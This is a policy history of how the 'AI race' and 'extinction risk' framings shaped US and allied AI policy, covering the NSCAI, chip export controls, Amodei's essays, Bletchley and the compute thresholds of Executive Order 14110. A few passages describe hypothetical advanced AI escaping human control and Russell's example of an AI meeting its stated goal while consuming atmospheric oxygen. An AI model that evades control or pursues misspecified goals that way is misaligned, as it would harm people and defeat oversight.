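There is a little evidence for the first steps. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls on technology and China's responses make each other more severe. But China was responding to the controls themselves, and it would probably have objected to losing access to chips however the United States had described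 them.

China has not clearly begun racing toward AGI in response to American rhetoric. Its published plans still make little mention of AGI, almost nine years after Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the rhetoric of a race. Critics who cite those plans as evidence that the race is a fiction must therefore accept that American rhetoric has not yet produced one, at least in public. Rendall and colleagues accordingly warn that China may come to feel it has to race.

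Supporters of racing can reply that China would pursue AI leadership whatever Americans said. Its goal of leading the world by 2030 comes from a July 2017 plan, which predates most of the American statements described here. That plan did, however, cite other countries' AI strategies as a reason for China to act.

The race framing may do more immediate damage to cooperation. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international rules on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Yet the week after the event, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading them.

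## The National Security Commission on AI and the controls on chip exports

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president from 2019 to 2021, gave the race argument its fullest official treatment. Several of its recommendations became law. One of its members moved to the White House, where a small group of officials acted on the related idea that the United States could hold back China's AI by limiting the country's supply of chips.

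### How the commission got its proposals into law

Congress created the commission in the defence authorisation act that President Trump signed in August 2018. Congress told it to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for national security, according to EPIC, a privacy group that later sued the commission. Congress also asked for advice on national competitiveness and on keeping a technological advantage, according to the preface to the commission's *Final Report*. Lawmakers had therefore framed AI as a competition before the commission had any members, and the commission was unlikely to reject that framing.

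The defence and commerce secretaries and senior members of six congressional committees chose the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chairman. The other members included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services, senior AI managers from Microsoft and Google, and Jason Matheny, the director of the Georgetown research centre CSET.

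The commission sent Congress recommendations every few months, instead of publishing a single report as many commissions do, so that members could add them to the yearly defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes. Its final report of March 2021, which runs to 756 pages according to the law firm McGuireWoods, came with draft bills and executive orders. Schmidt said that year that the idea was to have "a hundred pages of legislation that they could just pass", as quoted in *Ex-Google CEO used vast network of political connections*, an article in the conservative outlet TheBlaze. The drafts removed an obstacle, because a congressional office may like a proposal but never find the time to write the bill.

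The commission also planned for a possible change of president. In April 2019, six weeks after it began work, its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, proposed moving its end date from October 2020 to March 2021. In emails that EPIC (2020) obtained, Bajraktari wrote that the commission would use the extra months for "socializing our report" with the incoming administration. This resembles Kingdon's account of advocates who prepare a solution and wait for a policy window to open, except that the commission could also ask Congress to extend its term until one did.

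The commission's language changed little over time. NSCAI's 2020 *First Quarter Recommendations* referred to efforts to "win the AI competition", and the commission called its final report "a strategy for winning the AI era". In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that opened the report, Schmidt and Work warned that Americans had "not yet grappled" with how deeply AI would affect their economy and security.

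### How many recommendations became law

Lawmakers put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defence act for fiscal year 2021, its former spokesperson Tara Rigler told the AI newsletter The Batch. That is the clearest count available, though Rigler had a reason to make the commission look effective. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* also reports that the recommendations entered more than 190 laws in 2021, but Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year. The newsletter probably confused laws with bills. The commission had claimed on Twitter that its work inspired "hundreds of bills--some already law".

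The next year's act included more of the commission's recommendations. Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik won nearly a dozen amendments in committee that came directly from the commission, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*. The advocacy group With Honor counted seven of the commission's priorities in the final text. Congress also ordered the Pentagon to report every year on what it had done about the recommendations, as ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* records. This requirement kept the recommendations in front of officials after the commission had closed.

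It is hard to say whether 19 is a lot, because Rigler's figure comes without a total and the commission's recommendations varied greatly in size. For comparison, FDD (2020), a Washington think tank, reports that commissions not set up after a disaster have historically had about 31 percent of their recommendations adopted in full. A sister commission on cybersecurity got 25 of its 52 legislative proposals into the same 2021 act.

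One of the commission's proposals was a committee of Pentagon and intelligence officials to guide priorities for new technology. The House included a "steering committee on emerging technology" as section 241 of its defence bill, according to the legislation database Bill Sponsor. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations* reported that the commission publicly urged Congress to keep the committee while it was settling the final version. The final act included the committee as section 236.

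There is good evidence that the commission influenced the text, because it proposed the committee and campaigned for it openly. The effect on policy was smaller. Section 236 permits the defence secretary to set up the committee but does not require it, and the committee was to expire in October 2024, according to the summary *DOD: Steering committee on emerging technology*. A statute that only permits an action can bind a government less than an instruction in an executive order does.

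The commission had less success with money. It wanted federal spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. Federal Budget IQ (2021) added up more than $170 billion in funding proposals over several years and advised readers to treat them as "aspirational", because Congress had little room in its budget. In 2022 the Senate's version of the defence act offered $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations. Schmidt, however, claimed that the commission had helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion", a remark that Warren (2022) quotes from CNBC. His claim is weak evidence, because he chaired the commission and many other people were also trying to enlarge the bill.

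### What EPIC's lawsuit revealed

In its first year the commission met five times as a full body, held dozens of working group meetings and heard more than 100 briefings, all closed to the public. EPIC sued in September 2019, and in December Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was a government agency and had to release records on request. In June 2020 he ruled that it also had to open its meetings. The preface to the final report presents the public sessions and more than 2,500 pages of released records as signs of the commission's commitment to transparency, although the commission had argued in court against both requirements.

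The most useful record for the history of the race framing is an email that Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic leader, sent to Schmidt on 17 April 2019. Schumer shared a draft bill, asked for Schmidt's thoughts and signed the email "Your friend". The draft proposed $100 billion over five years for a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation and warned that "whichever country wins the race in key technologies" would be the superpower of the future.

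The commission had published nothing by then, so Schumer cannot have taken the phrase from its reports. Schmidt may have influenced him in conversation, since Schumer mentions "other things we discussed" in his message. Nearly four weeks later, Schmidt asked his staff to draft a reply and suggested helping the senator with "priorities". The directorate became law in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Schumer was already using the framing when the commission was five weeks old. Someone who compared only the commission's final report with the act would miss this and might conclude that the framing had passed from the commission to Congress.

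Other emails show how much effort the commission put into its relations with Congress. In June 2019 Schmidt and Work briefed Senate staff, then thanked aides to the two party leaders and called them "our most important customer". Matheny sent his fellow commissioners a $2.2 billion AI bill the day before two senators introduced it, and Schmidt suggested a strong statement of support. The bill proposed a coordination office and an advisory committee similar to those Congress created in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Again, the senators had a bill before the commission had made any recommendations.

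EPIC also obtained outside presentations to the commission. According to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), one treated American AI policy as direct competition with China and argued that the United States was adopting AI too slowly. It shows what the commissioners heard, but they had been appointed to study that competition and would have heard the argument elsewhere. The records also have large gaps, because officials blacked out most of the analysis in the emails and withheld all of Schmidt's 38-page financial disclosure.

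### Schmidt's investments

In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. His spokesperson said he had followed all disclosure rules. The public could not check this at the time because the government kept his disclosures secret. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* cites a later count of at least 57 AI companies that had received money from his venture funds or funds in which he held a stake.

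Senator Elizabeth Warren drew on the CNBC report and others in a letter to the defence secretary that December. She wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies, and that the commission's recommendations could direct public money to them. Her example was Rebellion Defense, which his venture firm had backed and the Air Force had selected for contracts worth up to $950 million. She asked whether Schmidt had received any waivers from ethics rules. She did not establish that he had broken an ethics rule or that a recommendation had led to the Rebellion contract.

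Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, argues more broadly that industry had captured the commission. Google, Oracle and Amazon compete for defence contracts, and their executives sat on the commission, which called for more spending on AI. Winters says the final report paid only "lip service" to privacy and accountability. This is somewhat unfair, since EPIC's own account of the case lists several safeguards the report recommended, including risk assessments and an independent auditor for government AI systems. EPIC's stronger point is that the report proposed no binding limits on how the government could use AI.

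Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* found from tax filings that Schmidt's foundation put almost $17 million into a fund feeding the Chinese investment firm Hillhouse Capital in 2019, while he was warning about China's AI. Hillhouse held shares in several Chinese AI companies. The investment makes Schmidt look inconsistent, but it does not fit the idea that he talked up the Chinese threat purely for profit, because restrictions on Chinese technology companies could have cost the fund money.

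The commission would probably have taken a competitive view of AI under any chairman, because Congress had asked it to. Schmidt's wealth and contacts may have had more effect on how many people in Washington listened to it. After the commission ended, he set up a private think tank that hired at least a dozen of its staff.

### The chokepoint idea

A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain that few companies control and nobody can easily bypass. The argument for AI chip controls is that the United States can limit a rival's AI by limiting its access to chips. Developers need algorithms, data and computing power, which Ben Buchanan, then at CSET, called the "AI triad" in a 2020 paper. Computing power is easier to control than the other two because customs officers can stop chips at a border, while researchers publish many algorithms and data is easy to copy.

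Few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the leading AI chips sold worldwide. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using American and Japanese equipment and lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. If these countries cooperate, China cannot buy the best chips or the tools to make its own.

The chip export controls can hold China back only if better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of computing power. China must also need many years to build its own supply chain, and smuggled chips and foreign data centres must not fill the gap in the meantime. Even then, the controls cost American companies sales that would have paid for research.

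CSET published much of the early work on the idea. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), its researchers Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn proposed strict limits on exports of chipmaking equipment. China would then have to keep buying its advanced chips from democracies, which could refuse particular customers, such as the Chinese military. A year later, the commission's final report similarly recommended that the United States stay two generations of chips ahead of China and work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China advanced lithography machines.

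The idea was also circulating privately at the top of the commission. In June 2019 Work sent Schmidt what he called a "must-read" paper on the geopolitics of hardware, and Schmidt replied that it was "quite accurate". The released emails hide the author's name and Schmidt's analysis, so they don't show whether Schmidt favoured controls.

### From CSET to the White House

WIRED's account of the chip controls follows the idea through Matheny, Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who had all worked at CSET before joining the Biden administration in 2021. Matheny took a senior White House post on technology and national security in the month the commission published its final report. Chhabra ran the technology directorate of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Buchanan went to the White House science office and later became Biden's special adviser on AI. Khan, who wrote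 much of CSET's work on chips, also joined the National Security Council staff.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, as saying in September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department announced the controls, which required licences to sell China advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them, and restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories that produced advanced chips. The controls went further than Khan and Flynn's proposal, which had relied on China continuing to buy most of its chips abroad.

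A staff appointment can carry an idea into policy more directly than a report can. An appointee helps write the first draft, answers objections in private meetings, and is still there when lawyers rewrite the text. Researchers who compare documents may miss this influence. But an appointment may also reflect what a president's team already wanted. If Sullivan's staff hired people from CSET because they agreed with them about China, that agreement predated the appointments.

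Several facts suggest that some controls would have come anyway. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) dates the start of the tightening to Trump's first term, when officials cut the telecoms company Huawei off from American chip technology. Members of both parties in Congress supported restrictions. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez, the Commerce official who ran the controls, justified them by saying that AI would drive the future of military operations, a view he could have reached without a think tank. Matheny had also left for RAND, another research organisation, a few months before the rule came out.

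The three appointees probably influenced the design more. Trump's officials had mostly targeted named companies, whereas the 2022 rule set performance limits for AI chips and applied them to all of China. This fits the appointees' view that computing power would decide who led in AI. The evidence consists of dates, earlier papers and documented access. Drafts of the rule, or testimony about what Commerce was planning before 2021, would be stronger evidence.

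Private money has supported White House staff more directly. According to Winters, Politico reported in 2022 that Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salary of an official who became chief of staff at the White House science office. The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) describes a working group that Schmidt convened in 2020 to prepare technology policy towards China for a Biden administration. Neither fact ties him to the chip rule, but both show that one wealthy person had several routes into the same few offices.

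### Amodei's essays

In October 2024, two years after the controls began, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the chokepoint idea its best-known public defence in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good AI could do. He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure their own chip supply, develop AI quickly, and deny or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use military superiority as the stick and offer countries that joined a share in AI's benefits as the carrot, until its opponents found it better to give up competing.

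Amodei's essay cannot have inspired the 2022 controls. He credited the name "entente" to a forthcoming RAND paper, and Matheny was running RAND by then, so Amodei seems to have borrowed from policy researchers.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that resembled the essay's plan. Close allies could buy AI chips freely, most other countries faced limits, and China remained shut out. Nover's *Biden has one week left* described the rule as mainly a way to maintain American dominance. The rule came three months after the essay, but a common source explains the resemblance better than the essay's influence does, because officials had been extending the controls since 2023 and the people writing the rule knew the same research.

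Amodei returned to chips later that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong model that it said was cheap to train, and many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that costs had been falling for everyone, so the model was about as cheap as expected. He expected companies to spend the savings on training better models, and the most capable systems to still need millions of chips. He therefore thought the controls would help determine whether only the United States and its allies had such systems or China had them too.

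A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei again argued against selling chips to China. By then President Trump had announced that he would allow some of the sales, and Amodei's essays did not change Trump's mind. His administration had different officials from the previous one and a different view of how to win. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and doesn't sell chips, so the policy Amodei wanted would have cost his company little.

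### The same race, with chips for sale

Nvidia had used the goal of American leadership to argue against the controls. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure and said they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own technology. The Washington think tank ITIF made a similar case that month in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025). It accepted a ban on selling to China's military but thought that giving up the whole Chinese market was "a cure worse than the disease".

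Officials took up the argument. In July Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. For David Sacks, winning similarly meant a world that runs on American technology. Both men treated chips as a product and the race as a contest for customers, whereas in Amodei's version of the race chips were a scarce resource to keep from a rival.

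The policy has changed direction several times since.

| Date | What the US government did | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued Biden's worldwide rule, which the Trump administration dropped in May | Tighter, then reversed |
| April 2025 | Halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits | Tighter |
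| July 2025 | Said it would allow H20 sales again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Announced sales of the more powerful H200 to approved customers | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began to consider H200 licences case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Required licences for renting restricted chips in other countries | Tighter |

Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the H20 decisions came only three months apart. For the H200, the government would take 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Neither version of the race argument explains this charge. If the chips would help China win, the charge would be poor compensation, and if selling them would help America win, it would only make them harder to sell. Trump had also discussed chip purchases with President Xi Jinping at a summit in October 2025.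 Revenue and trade diplomacy probably mattered at least as much as any theory of AI leadership.

The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly China can replace American chips. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls bought time but pushed Chinese companies to find workarounds and build their own supply chain. But Feith cites a low estimate of Huawei's output, which suggests that Huawei cannot soon fill the gap left by Nvidia. If so, each chip sold would add a good deal to what China can do. Beijing can also see the hope of making Chinese developers dependent on American chips, which is another weakness of that approach. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20.

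Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The Commerce Department moved to stop this in mid-November 2026, as Trump prepared for more talks with Xi, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which relays research by the chip analysis firm of that name, the rule treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export and gives companies until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut customers off. The firm estimates that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China, and that the rule has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business.

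The tightening came during a scandal at Nvidia. Huang resigned in November after reports of an affair with a woman alleged to be a Chinese spy, and the board reappointed him 11 days later. The scandal drew attention to chip smuggling and to what critics called lax enforcement by the Commerce Department. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) described a debate over whether Washington was doing enough to keep chips from its rival "in the race to dominate artificial intelligence". Nvidia had by then stopped selling AI chips to China despite having American approval, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was making "major changes in our marketplace".

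On 30 November Nvidia announced that companies renting out its chips would have to verify who was using them and where. It also said it would support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers. Huang said the measures would "sustain America's ability to compete and lead", according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). He had spent the previous year arguing that America would lead by selling more chips abroad. Three days after the announcement, he answered senators' questions about smuggling.

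The race framing put some limits on policy. Hardly anyone in Washington argued that it didn't matter who led in AI, and even when Trump allowed H200 sales, he held back Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line of chips. Within those limits, an official's belief in the race wasn't enough to predict whether a Chinese company could buy an H200 in 2026. Biden's officials, Trump's officials, Anthropic and Nvidia all said they wanted America to win, but the rules changed with the people in office, the state of talks with China and, that November, a scandal.

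## "Risk of extinction": from open letters to government speeches and orders

In the extinction framing, the danger is that future AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, whichever country built them. This differs from the race framing, in which the main danger is that another country gets ahead. Under the extinction framing, it seems sensible to test the most advanced models, slow down their development and cooperate with rivals, including China.

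This argument needs four premises: developers will build AI that outperforms people at most things, they may fail to give it the goals they intend, people will be unable to stop it once it is running, and governments can lower the risk by acting beforehand. The second premise is the least intuitive. In an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, the investor Ian Hogarth retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The United Nations asks a very capable AI to make the oceans less acidic, and specifies that the by-products must be non-toxic and harmless to fish. The AI invents a catalyst that meets every condition but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

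People concerned with present harms focus on systems already in use, such as facial recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person. They tend to want rules on discrimination, privacy and liability. Other risks fall between present harms and extinction. Criminals or terrorists could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons without superintelligence, and governments that quoted warnings about extinction often addressed these risks first.

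### The open letters of March and May 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 1,800 people had signed it by the time Hogarth wrote his essay, including Elon Musk and Hogarth himself. Some signatures turned out to be fake, and some researchers whose work the letter cited disagreed with it. No government imposed a pause.

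On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter second appeal, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence of 22 words declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explained on its web page that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to show how many experts took those risks seriously.

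The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities also signed, but Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). US congressman Ted Lieu and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, signed as well, so the statement had some support inside government from early on.

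The sentence gives no probability, date, mechanism or remedy. People who disagreed about all four could sign it, and a politician could quote it in support of almost any AI policy. The March letter made a specific demand that governments could only accept or refuse, which may be why leaders preferred to quote the later sentence.

### The sentence in the European Parliament

On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her annual State of the Union speech. She credited it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" (von der Leyen, 2023).

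The statement had much less influence on the policies she announced. The first was to finish the AI Act, which she had promised before taking office in 2019 and the Commission had proposed two years before the statement appeared. Another was to let AI start-ups train models on Europe's supercomputers, which does nothing to prevent extinction and might slightly speed up AI development. She also wanted a global panel of experts on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The statement may have encouraged that idea, although it had not proposed it.

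This looks more like justification than persuasion, though von der Leyen may have been sincerely alarmed and had few other plans ready to announce.

### Ian Hogarth and the British taskforce

Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies, including Anthropic. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that develops on its own and can transform the world around it. He complained that companies were racing to build one without knowing how to do it safely. In 2021 the leading laboratories employed fewer than 100 people on alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match human intentions. These employees made up about 2 percent of DeepMind's staff and 7 percent of OpenAI's.

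The essay's most radical proposal was a thought experiment called "the Island". Experts would try to build God-like AI only in a highly secure, isolated facility, and governments would outlaw all other attempts. Companies could sell the results only once they were proven safe.

Two months later the British government made Hogarth chair of its new AI taskforce. Despite the timing, the official announcement gives little evidence that the essay changed national policy. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, dated 18 June 2023, does not mention the essay. It praises his commercial experience and the annual *State of AI* report he had co-written since 2018. It also shows that ministers had committed the taskforce's initial £100 million in April. Longreads (2023) was already recommending the essay on 14 April, so the essay and the funding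 commitment came within weeks of each other, and a government is unlikely to have found £100 million that quickly because of an article.

The appointment may have affected how the taskforce spent the money. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and he recruited researchers who shared his concerns. But he told TIME (*Ian Hogarth*, 2023) that the taskforce would prioritize near-term risks such as cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens. The government adopted neither the essay's main slogan nor its boldest idea, the Island.

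Hogarth worked unpaid and agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) raised questions about another member, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He had been a technical adviser to the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and was living with its executive director in 2017 when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he then worked. The government did not answer when the newspaper asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. These links show how small the field was, but they are not evidence that any decision changed as a result.

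### Rishi Sunak and the Bletchley Declaration

A week before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, Prime Minister Sunak (2023) quoted the same 22 words in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, but hedged them more than von der Leyen had. He said he did not want to be alarmist and that some experts thought such a catastrophe would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when the biggest developers themselves warned of the risk.

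Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models for risks ranging from bias to loss of control, and said companies should not be "marking their own homework". He chose not to "rush to regulate", because the government did not yet understand the technology well enough to write good laws. The government backed the announcement with staff and money. The plan placed little extra burden on the companies, because they had already promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

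On 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint text at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and to problems of control, but does not contain the word "extinction". It says that fairness, privacy and bias are also critically important.

| Text | Words for the worst outcome | What accompanied them |
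|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | "the risk of extinction from AI" | No specific policy |
| von der Leyen, September 2023 | The same sentence in full | The AI Act, a global expert panel and supercomputers for start-ups |
| Sunak, October 2023 | The same sentence in full, with hedges | The AI Safety Institute, an expert panel and no immediate regulation |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Cooperation on research and national policies based on risk |

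The United States and China both signed, which is rare for a text about AI risk. Getting so many governments to agree may have required milder language, but without earlier drafts we cannot tell whether anyone proposed the stronger word. The countries promised to cooperate on research and to act "as appropriate", which left each free to decide what that meant.

### From research papers to 10^26 operations

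President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, two days before the summit. Its most specific safety rule depended on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a company can estimate training compute before anyone knows what the finished model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds mainly as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look.

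The order set the general threshold at 10^26 operations. An estimate in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) puts GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10^25, so a model needed about four and a half times as much computation as GPT-4 to reach the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

Cloud companies also had to report computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough connections between machines. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. In practice it would take longer, because machines rarely run at full speed.

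Developers of models above the threshold had to notify the government before training. They also had to report who possessed the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how the weights were protected, and the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not require red-teaming, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that companies would feel strong pressure to do it anyway, because having nothing to report would look irresponsible.

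The idea can be traced clearly from Senate testimony to the order. In April 2023 Matheny, by then head of RAND, urged the government to require reports on large computing clusters, training runs and models (Matheny (2023), *Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee). Matheny suggested using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In September a RAND colleague gave the Senate six recommendations, the first of them about large clusters (Alstott (2023), *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). Biden's order, issued six months after Matheny's testimony, used the Act for much the same purpose as Matheny had suggested.

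Senator Ted Cruz later wrote to Matheny that the order contained all six recommendations. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz said that Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND was helping with the order. He also cited a *Politico* report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section with the reporting rules. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz opposed the order and wanted to show that outsiders had too much influence over it, but the recommendations and the order are both public, so readers can compare them.

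Few claims of influence on AI policy have this much support, which includes earlier texts, similar proposals, known access and an admission by RAND's head. But the evidence doesn't show what the White House would have written without RAND. White House staff included Matheny's former colleagues from CSET, who already favoured controlling AI through computing power and might have proposed something similar.

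Other research probably came too late to be a source. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies identify customers who used enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4. It came out in October, the same month as the order, though officials could have seen drafts.

It is less clear how much the fear of extinction influenced the rule. The lower threshold for biological models suggests that the rule's drafters were also thinking about weapons. A reporting rule is useful against either danger, and officials could support it without agreeing on which was worse.

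*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the 10^26 threshold arbitrary and points out that researchers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation. By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an estimate of two publicly available models above it in April 2025 and forecasts about 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 45 to 148.

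### Donors, fellows and think tanks

Critics of the order noticed that many of the people who promoted such rules had the same funder, Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 it gave RAND $16 million for work on AI risk, according to Cruz's letter. It also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks. Matheny sat on Horizon's board.

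A fellowship of this kind works much like a staff appointment, except that a donor helps to choose or pay the person. The office gets expertise it could not otherwise afford, and the fellow can attend meetings and draft documents. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) gives the example of Max Katz, whom an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then helped lead the Senate's AI forums in 2023. The paper calls this direct institutional influence, but Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, before Katz arrived, and was an obvious choice. The example shows that Katz had access, but someone would need to find a provision he had changed to show that he had influence.

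The financial links were also less direct than they can look. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Ben Buchanan's salary while he worked on AI at the White House, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying a White House adviser. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

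Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and Cruz argued that large AI companies were using such fellows to push rules that would protect them from competitors. The reporting threshold is an odd example of such a rule, because it applied only to companies that could afford the largest training runs, though it might have burdened smaller rivals once they reached the same scale.

In November 2025, David Sacks made the broader accusation that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in too many ways for the poll to show the foundation's effect on opinion. According to Fortune (2025), the foundation replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and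 realise its benefits.

The donors seem mostly to have funded people who already believed in the risk, so their influence doesn't fit either persuasion or capture very well. The money probably changed few minds, but it gave those people more time, training and access than people with other views.

### The critics' case

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic case for existential risk from AI. Bareis had earlier studied national AI strategies with Katzenbach. The three researchers searched two scholarly databases in September 2024 and narrowed 188 publications to 81. At least two of them read each one. They found bold claims with little support, and definitions of AI that relied on consciousness or self-awareness. One publication, for instance, suggested that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Few of the publications discussed who owns AI, what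 infrastructure it needs or how institutions might respond.

This is a fair criticism of those 81 papers, but a weaker one of the whole argument, because the review excluded preprints and company reports, where much of the serious technical work on AI risk appears. Russell's ocean example, for instance, does not require a conscious machine. Bareis and colleagues also claim that Marc Andreessen helped bring the existential risk agenda into American policy, although his best-known essay on the subject attacks that agenda.

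Others object that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that such talk also suits AI companies, whose leaders can present themselves as humanity's guardians while they keep building. O'Sullivan points out that Biden's order mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination but placed its strongest requirements on the largest models. That is broadly right, though O'Sullivan overstates those requirements in saying that companies had to prove their models stayed within safety limits. The order may have focused on the largest models partly for legal reasons, since the Defense Production Act gave Biden a ready way to demand information on grounds of national defence.

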